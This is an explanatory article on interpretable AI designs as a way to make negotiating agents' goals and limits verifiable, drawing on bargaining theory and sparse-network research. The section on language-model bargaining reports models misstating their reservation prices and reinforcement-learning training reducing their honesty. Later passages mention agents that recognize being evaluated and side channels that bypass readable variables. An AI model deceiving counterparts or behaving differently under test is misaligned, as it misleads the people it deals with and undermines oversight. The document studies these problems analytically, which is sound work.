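# Inherently interpretable architectures as candidates for legible AI agents

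## What one agent needs to know about another before a deal

Developers build or train an inherently interpretable AI system so that a reader can directly follow specified parts of its computation. For example, the reader might be able to inspect a short list of named concepts or a page of source code. Most current AI systems can't be read this way. They are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numerical connection strengths, and training sets those numbers without recording what they do.

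One use for inherently interpretable architectures is in AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate for the people who run them. An agent's counterpart, the human or AI it deals with, has reasons to check the agent before agreeing to a deal. Tests can show much of what an agent can do, but its goals and the worst deal it would accept are harder to discover, because the agent may gain by hiding them. A legible agent is one whose goals and limits a counterpart can read and check from how it is built.

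In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued that agents can seldom infer each other's full strategies from behaviour, and often do better to learn the preferences, beliefs and private information that cause it. They added that agents with conflicting interests may have reasons to misrepresent their preferences. By the 1980s, economists had worked out much of what follows from that incentive. They had human traders in mind, but their mathematics doesn't depend on the traders being human.

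### Reservation values and the reason to misstate them

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of bargaining between AI systems, gives the example of a seller who can get $1.00 for a kilogram of rice on the open market and a buyer who can get the same rice elsewhere for $2.00. The seller will not take less than $1.00, and the buyer will not pay more than $2.00. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept, equal to the worth of its best alternative to a deal. In price bargaining, the usual term is reservation price. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away, and the $1.00 gap is the surplus they have to divide. At $1.50, each gains 50 cents, while at $1.10, the buyer gains 90 cents and the seller gains 10.

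Each party's reservation value is usually private information, a fact relevant to the deal that one party knows and the other cannot observe. If both knew both values, they would have only the split to argue about. Because the buyer can't observe the seller's value, the seller can claim to have another customer waiting at $1.80. The seller loses nothing by saying so, and a buyer who believes it will pay at least $1.80. The buyer has the same reason to claim that a shop down the road charges $1.20.

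Both parties know that the other has this reason, so both discount what they hear, even when it is true. A seller who really has a customer willing to pay $1.80 sounds the same as one who is bluffing. If the buyer assumes a bluff and refuses to go above $1.50, the seller sells the rice to the other customer, and the two lose a deal worth 20 cents to them together.

### A worthwhile deal that two careful traders miss

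Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson formalized this loss in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In their game, often called a double auction, a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade, and in the standard version the price is halfway between the two offers. Otherwise, there is no trade.

Suppose each trader's value for the object lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every figure equally likely, and each trader knows only its own. Write v for the buyer's value and c for the seller's. The game then has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither trader gains by departing alone, in which the offers are:

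- buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12
- seller's ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

The seller's side shows where such a rule comes from. Suppose the seller's value is 0.50 and it expects the buyer to follow the bidding rule, so that bids fall evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. An honest ask of 0.50 leads to a trade three times in eight, with an average profit of 0.0625 per trade, or about 0.023 per attempt. The equilibrium ask of 0.583 leads to a trade only one time in four, but the average profit doubles to 0.125 per trade, or about 0.031 per attempt, so the seller earns a third more per attempt by overstating its value. Against a buyer who always bid its true value, the seller's most profitable ask would be even higher, about 0.67.

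If that seller meets a buyer whose value is 0.60, the buyer bids 0.483 and the seller asks 0.583. They don't trade, although a deal would have produced a joint gain of 0.10.

Together, the two formulas imply that trade occurs only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) reports that the traders reach a deal with probability 9/32, about 28%, whereas a deal would benefit both with probability 1/2, so 7 in every 16 worthwhile deals fail. It gives their expected gain as 9/64, out of a possible 1/6. They still capture 84% of the possible gain because the deals that fail are the ones with little at stake.

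Each offer reveals its maker's value to anyone who knows the formulas, so after one of these failures, both traders can see from the opened offers that they missed a good deal. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that the equilibrium depends on both traders being committed to walking away anyway. If they expected a second round, they would make different offers in the first.

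The 84% also depends on each trader correctly predicting how the other bids. Experiments on people's first attempts at unfamiliar games suggest that many reason more crudely. Crawford considers two traders who each treat the other's offer as a random number between 0 and 1. They shade their offers more than they would in equilibrium and trade only when their values differ by at least 1/2, so they capture half of the possible gain. Traders who reason one step further, and best respond to such opponents, do better than the equilibrium. The loss can therefore be more or less than 16%, depending on how the traders reason.

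### No rule of bargaining removes the loss

A natural response is to look for better rules, perhaps with more rounds or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the search must fail. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent, each spread over an interval with no gaps, where the two intervals overlap. Under those conditions no bargaining procedure can meet all of these demands at once:

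- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise;
- each trader, knowing its own value, expects to lose nothing by taking part;
- each trader does best by reporting its value honestly;
- no outsider puts in money.

Dropping the demand for honesty gains nothing. For any procedure in which traders bluff, a mediator could ask both for their true values and then bluff for them exactly as they would have done. The outcomes would be the same, and neither trader would have a reason to lie to the mediator. Any limit on honest procedures therefore applies to all procedures. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, in the case with values between 0 and 1, the double auction already achieves the highest expected gain possible under any voluntary procedure.

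The obstacle is easiest to see in the payments. One way to encourage honesty is to have the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's. Each trader's report then affects only whether the trade happens, not the price that trader pays or receives, so neither gains by lying. But if the seller's value is 0.50 and the buyer's is 0.60, the buyer pays 0.50 and the seller is owed 0.60, leaving a shortfall of 0.10. Each trader is promised a gain of 0.10, but the trade creates only 0.10 in total. On average the shortfall is 1/6, the entire expected gain from trade. Entrance fees cannot cover it, because a seller with value 1 or a buyer with value 0 expects to gain nothing from the scheme and would refuse to pay. Ausubel and colleagues show that every other honest and efficient scheme has the same problem.

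The theorem does not apply when both sides know for certain that a gain exists, because every possible buyer values the object more than every possible seller does. A fixed price between the two ranges then works every time. The loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market. Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody can check either side's claims, so each side will report honestly only if doing so is profitable.

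AI agents might avoid this problem. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) suggest that computer systems could become much better than humans at making their internal workings legible to one another. If a buyer can verify a seller's reservation value, the seller no longer needs a financial reason to state it truthfully. But legibility can also hurt the seller. If it proves that its limit is $1.00 to a buyer who keeps their own limit of $2.00 secret, it can expect an offer of $1.01. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore study conditional disclosure, in which agents reveal their information only to counterparts bound to do the same.

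### The same incentive in war

The stakes of a deal can be as large as avoiding a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when a settlement on the same terms would spare both the cost of fighting. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each between $31 and $69. In general, if state A wins with probability p and the costs of war to A and its opponent are a and b, as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The ends of that range are the two states' reservation values.

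Private information can hide the range of settlements that both states would prefer to war. If each state is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Fully rational states with the same information would not disagree like this, so one of them must know something that the other doesn't, such as the strength of its weapons or its willingness to bear losses. Fearon's contribution was to ask why they don't share what they know. His answer is that a state bargaining for a better settlement has reasons to exaggerate its strength and resolve, so even honest statements aren't believed. On this account, the cause of war is whatever stops the states from informing each other, not ignorance alone.

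In Fearon's second explanation for war, the parties may see a good settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it, even when no facts are hidden. A counterpart who could read an agent's limit but not its future conduct would still face that problem. Fearon set aside leaders who act irrationally or leave the burdens of war to others, so his argument covers only some wars.

### What language models do when they bargain

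Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five large language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in a version of the double auction. In each trial, the same model played both buyer and seller. The two haggled over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna for up to six rounds, each sending a price and a free-form message in every round. Each model completed 80 trials in each of four conditions, which differed in who knew whose reservation price. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also rated how honestly informed agents, including its own copies, spoke about their own reservation prices. The scale ran from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (fully helpful, even against their own interest).

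| Who knows the other's reservation price | Deals reached | Buyer's share of surplus | Seller's share of surplus | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 99–100% | 50–56% | 43–50% | no rating |
| Seller only | 98–100% | 58–70% | 28–42% | seller 1.04–1.25 |
| Buyer only | 99–100% | 32–37% | 62–68% | buyer 1.01–1.26 |
| Neither | 98–100% | 40–53% | 46–60% | seller 0.96–1.35, buyer 1.45–1.81 |

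The ranges span the five models, and the honesty scores are low throughout. In one trial, a seller whose true limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". In another, a seller stated a minimum about a dollar above its real one.

Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed party will take most of the surplus, but here the uninformed party did. Uninformed agents opened with extreme offers, which exceeded the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. Informed agents made slightly less aggressive opening offers than usual and conceded more. These results don't establish that knowing a counterpart's limit is worthless, because each model played only against itself, and a smaller model that the researchers used for their training experiments did not show the reversal.

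The experiment also does not measure deals lost to distrust. Deal rates for these models were close to 100% in every condition, and every trial was designed so that a deal could produce a gain. For rice, sellers' minimum prices were between $1.20 and $2.10 and buyers' maximums were between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 would have suited every pair, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply in that situation. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents against a simulated opponent and included cases where no price was acceptable to both sides. The leading models closed nearly all the deals that were possible and differed mainly in how much they gained from them. So for now, the claim that AI agents will lose good deals because they cannot believe each other rests on theory.

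For their stronger evidence, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for deception. Sellers trained to face uninformed buyers pushed the price up by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on which of two training algorithms was used, and their honesty scores fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. With the harsher algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. Trained buyers pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35 points.

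These sellers closed fewer deals, by 13 and 28 percentage points. Their aggressive prices look like the main reason, because the harsher seller closed even fewer when the researchers removed the messages and left only the numbers. The honesty scores call for some caution, since the judge, GPT-5.2, exactly matched a human rater on only 27% of ratings in a small check. But a second judge from another company ranked the experiments almost identically and also found that training lowered honesty. A profit-trained agent's statements about its own limit are therefore poor evidence of that limit, and a counterpart has reason to want to inspect the agent's internals.

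### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

There are two broad ways to look inside a model. Post-hoc interpretability uses tools to work out what a model is doing when it was trained without regard to explanation. Inherent interpretability, also called intrinsic interpretability, builds readable parts into the model's design. A survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes the two by causal necessity. It counts a design as intrinsic if the computation passes through its readable parts, so that changing them directly changes the output.

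Suppose a negotiating agent contains a variable labelled "lowest acceptable price", set at $1.00. If the agent uses this variable to decide which offers to accept, raising it to $1.50 makes the agent turn down offers of $1.20. A post-hoc tool might estimate, perhaps correctly, that an ordinary network's limit is $1.00. But the estimate isn't part of the network, so changing it doesn't change the agent's behavior, and the other party has to trust the tool as well as the agent.

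In practice, some designs let information bypass the readable parts through a side channel, because forcing everything through those parts lowers performance. The survey still counts such designs as intrinsic, with partial fidelity to their stated structure. An agent bargaining with such a system has more reason for concern than most others who inspect it, because the labelled price could be $1.00 while the side channel carries an instruction to hold out for $1.80. Formal conditions on interpretability would set how much information may bypass the readable parts.

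Five families of design try to put the readable parts on the path:

- Sparse networks are neural networks in which most connection strengths are exactly zero, so that a reader can trace the few connections behind a given behaviour.
- Modular networks divide the work among separate components, so that a reader can ask which component handled what.
- Concept bottleneck models, in the description of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), route their predictions through a layer of human-understandable concepts.
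- Programmatic policies are rules for choosing actions in the form of source code, which a counterpart can read line by line or run.
- Neurosymbolic systems join neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or solvers, so that a network might interpret the other side's message while a written rule decides whether to accept the price.

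## Deciding what must be readable, and by what standard

Before choosing among these designs, a developer has to decide what a counterpart needs to read. An agent's capability is what it can do, its goal is what it prefers when it has a choice, and its reservation value is the worst terms it will accept. Suppose a publisher is hiring a translation agent. The agent's capability determines whether the translation will be good. Its goal affects the many small choices that no contract covers, and its reservation value determines whether any price suits both sides.

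Tests work best for measuring capability, but a failed test can mislead an observer about an agent's goal. An agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

### A goal does not determine a limit

Suppose a seller's agent's only goal is to make money, and the other party has verified this. The agent estimates that if the talks fail, it will get 100 from another buyer with probability 0.7, and 60 otherwise. Walking away is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, so the agent refuses anything lower. If it puts the probability at 0.5, its limit is 80. The agent would therefore reject an offer of 85 in the first case and accept it in the second, even though its goal is the same.

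The limit also depends on the options. If the other buyer might pay 110 instead of 100, the limit at probability 0.7 rises from 88 to 95. It also depends on the agent's attitude to risk, which is part of its goal. An agent that values money by its square root, so that each extra unit counts for less, would prefer a guaranteed 87 to the original gamble.

A verified limit also doesn't reveal the agent's goal. An agent could have a limit of 88 because it has a firm offer of 88 elsewhere, or because it cares nothing for money and is following an order not to sell for less. These two agents would behave differently as soon as the market moved.

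Zhang and colleagues separate these quantities in TERMS-Bench, their negotiation benchmark. In the benchmark's general form, each party has a reservation value, an outside option, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. In the version they ran, the outside option is worth zero to both sides, and the tested language model receives a reservation value as a hard constraint. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent bargains within a given limit, but doesn't test whether it could work out the right limit for itself.

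### Where a language model's limit sits

Other experiments also supply the limit as text. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. Each buyer's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, included a budget and instructions to reject anything above it and not to reveal it unless necessary. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents negotiating over a car receive new preferences in the system prompt at the start of each trial.

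The model's weights, the connection strengths set in training, don't change between trials. Someone who understood every weight would know how the agent treats a budget but not what the budget is in a given trial.

Reading the prompt alone isn't enough either. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers sometimes paid more than their budgets allowed and that sellers sometimes sold below cost. Buyers with large budgets also settled more readily, even at prices well below their limit, despite instructions to get the lowest price. The point at which such an agent walks away depends on the prompt and the weights together, along with any files or tools it consults during the talks.

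An owner can also set the agent's limit strategically. An owner willing to sell at 88 can tell the agent never to go below 95. A counterpart who reads 95 then knows the agent's limit but is misled about the owner's, and the owner may step in after the talks fail. If the owner can't step in, 95 is the real limit, and the owner has used the agent's legibility to bargain harder.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

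Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its observed choices. It represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a numerical score to each action in each situation. Most of its methods assume that the agent chooses well, with at most random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption.

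An agent can be modeled as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Applying p to R gives the policy π = p(R), the agent's rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees only π and has to infer p and R from it.

Take an agent that has a firm offer of 80 elsewhere. It accepts an offer of 90 and refuses one of 70. At least three pairs of reward and planner produce this behaviour:

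| Agent | Reward | Planner | Offered 90 | Offered 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-seeker | The money received | Pick the highest score | Accepts (90 against 80) | Refuses (70 against 80) |
| Money-hater | Minus the money received | Pick the lowest score | Accepts (−90 against −80) | Refuses (−70 against −80) |
| Rule-follower | Zero for everything | Accept 80 or more, whatever the reward | Accepts | Refuses |

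The money-hater wants to be poor and makes the wrong choice every time. It behaves exactly like the money-seeker at every possible price, so an observer could not tell them apart by making further offers. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy regardless. They assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so more data would not help.

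An observer might choose the simplest explanation, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. The money-hater differs from the money-seeker by two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The rule-follower's program needs little more than the policy itself, which any competing program must also generate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, but they don't get them from observation alone.

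Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The moves alone don't show whether the model places some value on keys or values only the goal and misjudges what keys are for.

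### How far the argument reaches

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simple rival explanations exist, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than those rivals. They support this by noting how much information a full account of human biases would take, how often people disagree about what is rational, and how long people have searched for a simple method without success.

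The sensible explanation, however long, could still be the shortest one available. The same argument would also seem to undermine physics, where a bare list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature. The money-hater is harder to dismiss, because it is nearly identical to the sensible explanation, however long that is. A defender of Occam's razor can reply that its two extra minus signs still make it longer, but the difference is so small that a different programming language could reverse it.

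Whether an agent loves or hates money matters to a counterpart when either its planner or its goals change. A software update that corrected the planner, for example, would turn the money-hater into an agent that gives its goods away. Without such a change, a counterpart who knew the agent's entire policy could predict its every decision without knowing its goals. In practice, a counterpart sees only a small part of the policy, which causes problems even with a fully competent agent.

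Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work in economics and machine learning on the problems of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They calculate that for an agent with 10 situations and three actions, 20 free numbers describe the policy, but it takes 321 to describe the rewards, beliefs and patience behind it. Different rewards can therefore produce identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

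Extra assumptions or experiments can narrow the range of rewards that would explain an agent's behavior. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant. Another common approach is to assume that the observer knows the reward for one action in every situation, such as zero for leaving. In a negotiation, the obvious choice is walking away, but the counterpart doesn't know what that is worth to the agent and is trying to find out.

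A verified goal makes behaviour more informative. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves. They could do this because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. A counterpart who had read an agent's goal could try to infer the beliefs behind the agent's limit in the same way.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show where such inferences can fail. In their example, a medical AI knows how well two treatments work for its usual patients. Their equations give treatment A a success rate of 40% and treatment B 60%, so the AI prescribes B. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs fit all the earlier observations equally well, but one predicts success rates of 20% for A and 80% for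 B in this new group, while the other predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. Even an observer who knows that the AI wants the highest success rate can't tell which treatment it will choose. An agent selling in an unfamiliar market poses the same problem, because its limit depends on what it believes about buyers it hasn't met.

Other players make an agent's rewards harder to infer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an observer who watches one player respond to a single fixed strategy. The observer can learn only each action's average reward against that strategy, again up to a constant. A record of sales to easy-going buyers may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent would treat a tough buyer.

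Agents may also recognize when someone is testing them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual guarantees of inverse reinforcement learning fail when an agent can react to being evaluated and the observer has limited time with it. Yet a counterpart may have only the agent's behaviour to judge it by. In its research agenda on cooperation and conflict, the Effective Altruism Foundation expects that advanced AI systems probably won't have easily identifiable goals, and so will have to signal them through their actions. It adds that the credibility of an agent's commitments likely depends on how interpretable the agent is to others.

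### Five conditions for a readable variable

Inspecting the agent's internals helps, because the money-seeker and the money-hater run different code, and a reader can see the minus signs. But someone still has to justify calling one component the goal and another the planner, and an ordinary neural network may have no component that fits either name. A useful standard therefore has to cover how components are labeled as well as how they work.

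*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the AI developer Guide Labs, proposes five conditions that apply to any named variable in a model. Suppose a negotiating agent has a variable labelled "reservation price", set to 88, and computes a score for accepting each offer.

**Nativeness** requires the computation to pass through the variable, as in the definition of intrinsic interpretability. The agent must use the 88 when it scores an offer, not just store it.

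**Agreement** requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change to within a tolerance ξ chosen in advance, so that |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ. Suppose the explanation implies that raising the variable from 88 to 95 will lower the score for accepting an offer of 90 by 2 points. A tester makes the change, runs the agent and sees the score fall by 1.7. The explanation passes if ξ is 0.5 and fails if ξ is 0.1.

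**Validity** means that a change counts as evidence only if training prepared the model to handle that kind of change. If the agent trained with limits between 50 and 150, setting the variable to 95 is a fair test. Setting it to −4,000 mostly shows how the agent responds to values far outside its training range.

**Interpretation** requires the label to describe accurately what the variable encodes. Suppose a variable labelled "reservation price" holds the price the agent hopes to get, and its true limit is lower. Raising the variable could still make the agent refuse more offers, by exactly the predicted amount, so the variable could meet the other conditions despite being mislabelled. Guide Labs also places leakage under interpretation. A variable leaks when it carries information beyond what its name describes. In Guide Labs' example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. A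 reservation price could leak information through its last digits, if 88.01 meant that the agent was facing a deadline.

**Coverage** requires the named variables together to account for at least a stated fraction of the output. The developer must also report the residual, the part of the output those variables don't account for. For example, an agent's score for accepting an offer is the sum of the named variables' contributions and the residual. If the named variables contribute +2 and the residual −3, the score is −1, and the agent may refuse the offer even though the readable part of the score is positive.

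Guide Labs presents this as a guarantee about specified questions and does not claim that the whole model is understandable. A language model could meet all five conditions for the topics it writes about without having a readable reservation price.

### What bargaining adds

The five conditions suit a developer who wants the model to be understood, but the owner of a bargaining agent may profit if it is not. The coverage condition, for example, allows part of the output to go unexplained. If the named variables account for 95% of the output on average, the remaining 5% could still decide every close deal.

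A counterpart therefore needs to know that no second route, such as a side channel, carries separate information about where the agent will walk away. The clearest case is a final offer, which the agent must take or leave. Earlier in a negotiation, an agent with a limit of 88 might reasonably refuse 90 in the hope of getting 93. Faced with a final offer, it should accept or refuse based only on the price and the displayed limit. A private message from the owner during the talks would also count as a second route if it changed that decision without changing the displayed limit. Finding such routes takes experiments that test whether the displayed goal and limit actually determine the agent's behavior.

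The displayed value must also be current. Suppose a counterpart reads a limit of 88 in the morning, and by noon the agent has lowered its estimate of getting 100 elsewhere from 0.7 to 0.5. The limit is now 80, so a counterpart who offers 88 pays up to 8 more than necessary. If the estimate had instead risen from 0.5 to 0.7, a counterpart who offered 81 based on the old limit of 80 would lose the deal. The negotiation itself can change the limit, because a generous offer is evidence that other buyers might be generous too.

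An agent could instead display the calculation behind its limit, including the 100, the 60 and the 0.7. The counterpart could then update the result as the market changes. But it would have to check three inputs rather than one, and the 0.7 is a belief that no outside record can confirm. Retraining can make an earlier inspection out of date, since models that perform equally well can work very differently inside. Even an up-to-date inspection is useful only with proof that the inspected agent is the one that will act.

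### What "shown to scale" means

A variable that meets all these requirements in a small demonstration may not do so in a useful agent. Evidence that a design scales has four parts:

- model size, usually given as the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model;
- the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) for language models and often in practice runs for agents that learn by acting;
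- the difficulty of the task;
- the share of the whole system that a reader can actually read.

A design has been shown to scale only as far as someone has built and tested a single system on all four. Success on one is little evidence of success on the others. Arghal and colleagues studied a model with about 20 billion parameters, but its task was to cross grids of at most 15 by 15 squares, and its accuracy fell as the grids got larger and had more obstacles.

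The readable share of a model needs particular care because developers can measure it in different ways. In Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter language model, the module that holds the named concepts makes up 4% of the parameters. The concepts could account for far more than 4% of each output, and the figure does not show whether a reader can follow how the other 96% of the parameters arrive at the concepts. For a counterpart, the most useful figure would be the share of accept-or-refuse decisions that the readable parts determine, especially when the offer is close to the limit.

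## Building with sparse networks

Designers of sparse networks try to make the parts of a neural network readable by removing most of the connections between them, rather than by adding a separate layer of named variables for a counterpart to inspect. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) and searched them for circuits, small sets of connected parts that each carry out one behaviour. The circuits they found do small jobs, such as closing a quotation mark, but the researchers could describe the simplest of them down to the individual connection.

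### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number, its activation. In an ordinary, dense network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron receives numbers from thousands of others. Most of these neurons seem to do many unrelated jobs, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

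A common explanation is superposition. On this view, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this mixing in a small model. They trained a language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer and at most eight active at a time. Each of the 20 neurons they inspected by hand responded to one recognizable thing, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. If one of those 150 represented a seller's minimum price, a counterpart who adjusted the dense neuron to test the price would also disturb the others.

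### Training with most weights at zero

The models that Gao and colleagues built are transformers, the standard design for language models, and they learned from Python code to predict the next token. In ordinary training, an optimizer repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to reduce the model's prediction errors. The OpenAI researchers added a second operation to every step:

1. The optimizer adjusts all the weights, including those currently at zero.
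2. In each weight matrix (the grid of weights that links one set of parts to the next), the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero and resets the others to exactly zero.

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. That fraction starts at 100% and usually falls over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight at zero can come back if an adjustment makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network.

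A neuron with so few connections can't easily assemble a concept spread across hundreds of places, so training favours keeping each concept in a few. The researchers allowed one dense component, a table that adjusts the scores for the next token based only on the latest token, so the sparse parts don't have to memorize which tokens commonly follow which.

A weight of exactly zero carries no influence. If no chain of nonzero weights led from some part of the network to the decision to accept an offer, a counterpart could rule out that part's influence on the decision without trusting the developer's labels. This check would rule out little in a dense network, where nearly every part has some route to every decision.

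### Finding the circuit for one task

A sparse model still has too many connections for anyone to read them all. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks and looked for the part of the model responsible for each. In every task, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the code defines a variable as either a set or a string, and the model has to choose the operation that fits. In a third, it has to use a file's name to decide whether the program should open the file for reading or for writing.

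The researchers divided the model into nodes and edges. A node can be a neuron, a channel in an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the shared channels that run through the whole network. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, they gave each node an adjustable number. When the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the input. A search then adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to minimize

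task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where the loss measures the model's errors on the task and k sets how heavily the search penalizes size. The aim is the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The researchers compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, performance on that task fell severely.

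### Two circuits, step by step

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. The first activates for either kind of mark, so it records where the string began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to end, an attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. The model then writes a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

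Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time explaining each circuit, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. To rule out a second route to the same prediction, a counterpart would have to account for the other 32 edges and anything elsewhere in the model that affects that prediction.

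The second circuit counts brackets. Python encloses lists in square brackets, so a list inside another list can end with two closing brackets in a row, and the model has to predict whether to write one or two. The circuit detects each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and stores the result in a single channel as a measure of nesting depth. A later attention layer applies a threshold to this average, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough.

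An average is an unreliable count because it depends on the number of tokens. If each opening bracket registers as 1 and every other token as 0, two opening brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.02 among 100. The circuit therefore implies that the model will stop closing nested lists correctly once they are long enough. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should also raise the average and make the model write two closing brackets after a simple list.

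Both predictions were right. The full, unpruned model made the error on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted behaviour on inputs that had not been used to find it. It also shows a risk for the owner of a legible agent, since a counterpart who discovered that the agent loses track of its limit in a long conversation could exploit this by prolonging the conversation.

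The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The main description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. The researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. The size of the depth channel's activation carries information, not just whether it is on or off. The same would be true of a channel representing an agent's reservation price, so a reader would need to know how each value affects the agent's decisions.

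### What sparsity costs

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by enlarging the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which allowed the connections to be arranged in more ways. But they found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

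Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Better methods could reduce the gap, but part of it comes from the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On the H100, a widely used chip, the units that multiply blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately. The researchers concluded that training a leading model this way will be infeasible.

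The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the activations of one model into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model, which was completing a double-quoted string, became much more likely to close it with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. A counterpart that inspected the sparse model in place of the dense one would still have to trust the bridges, as it would any other post-hoc tool.

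### A replication that questioned the circuits

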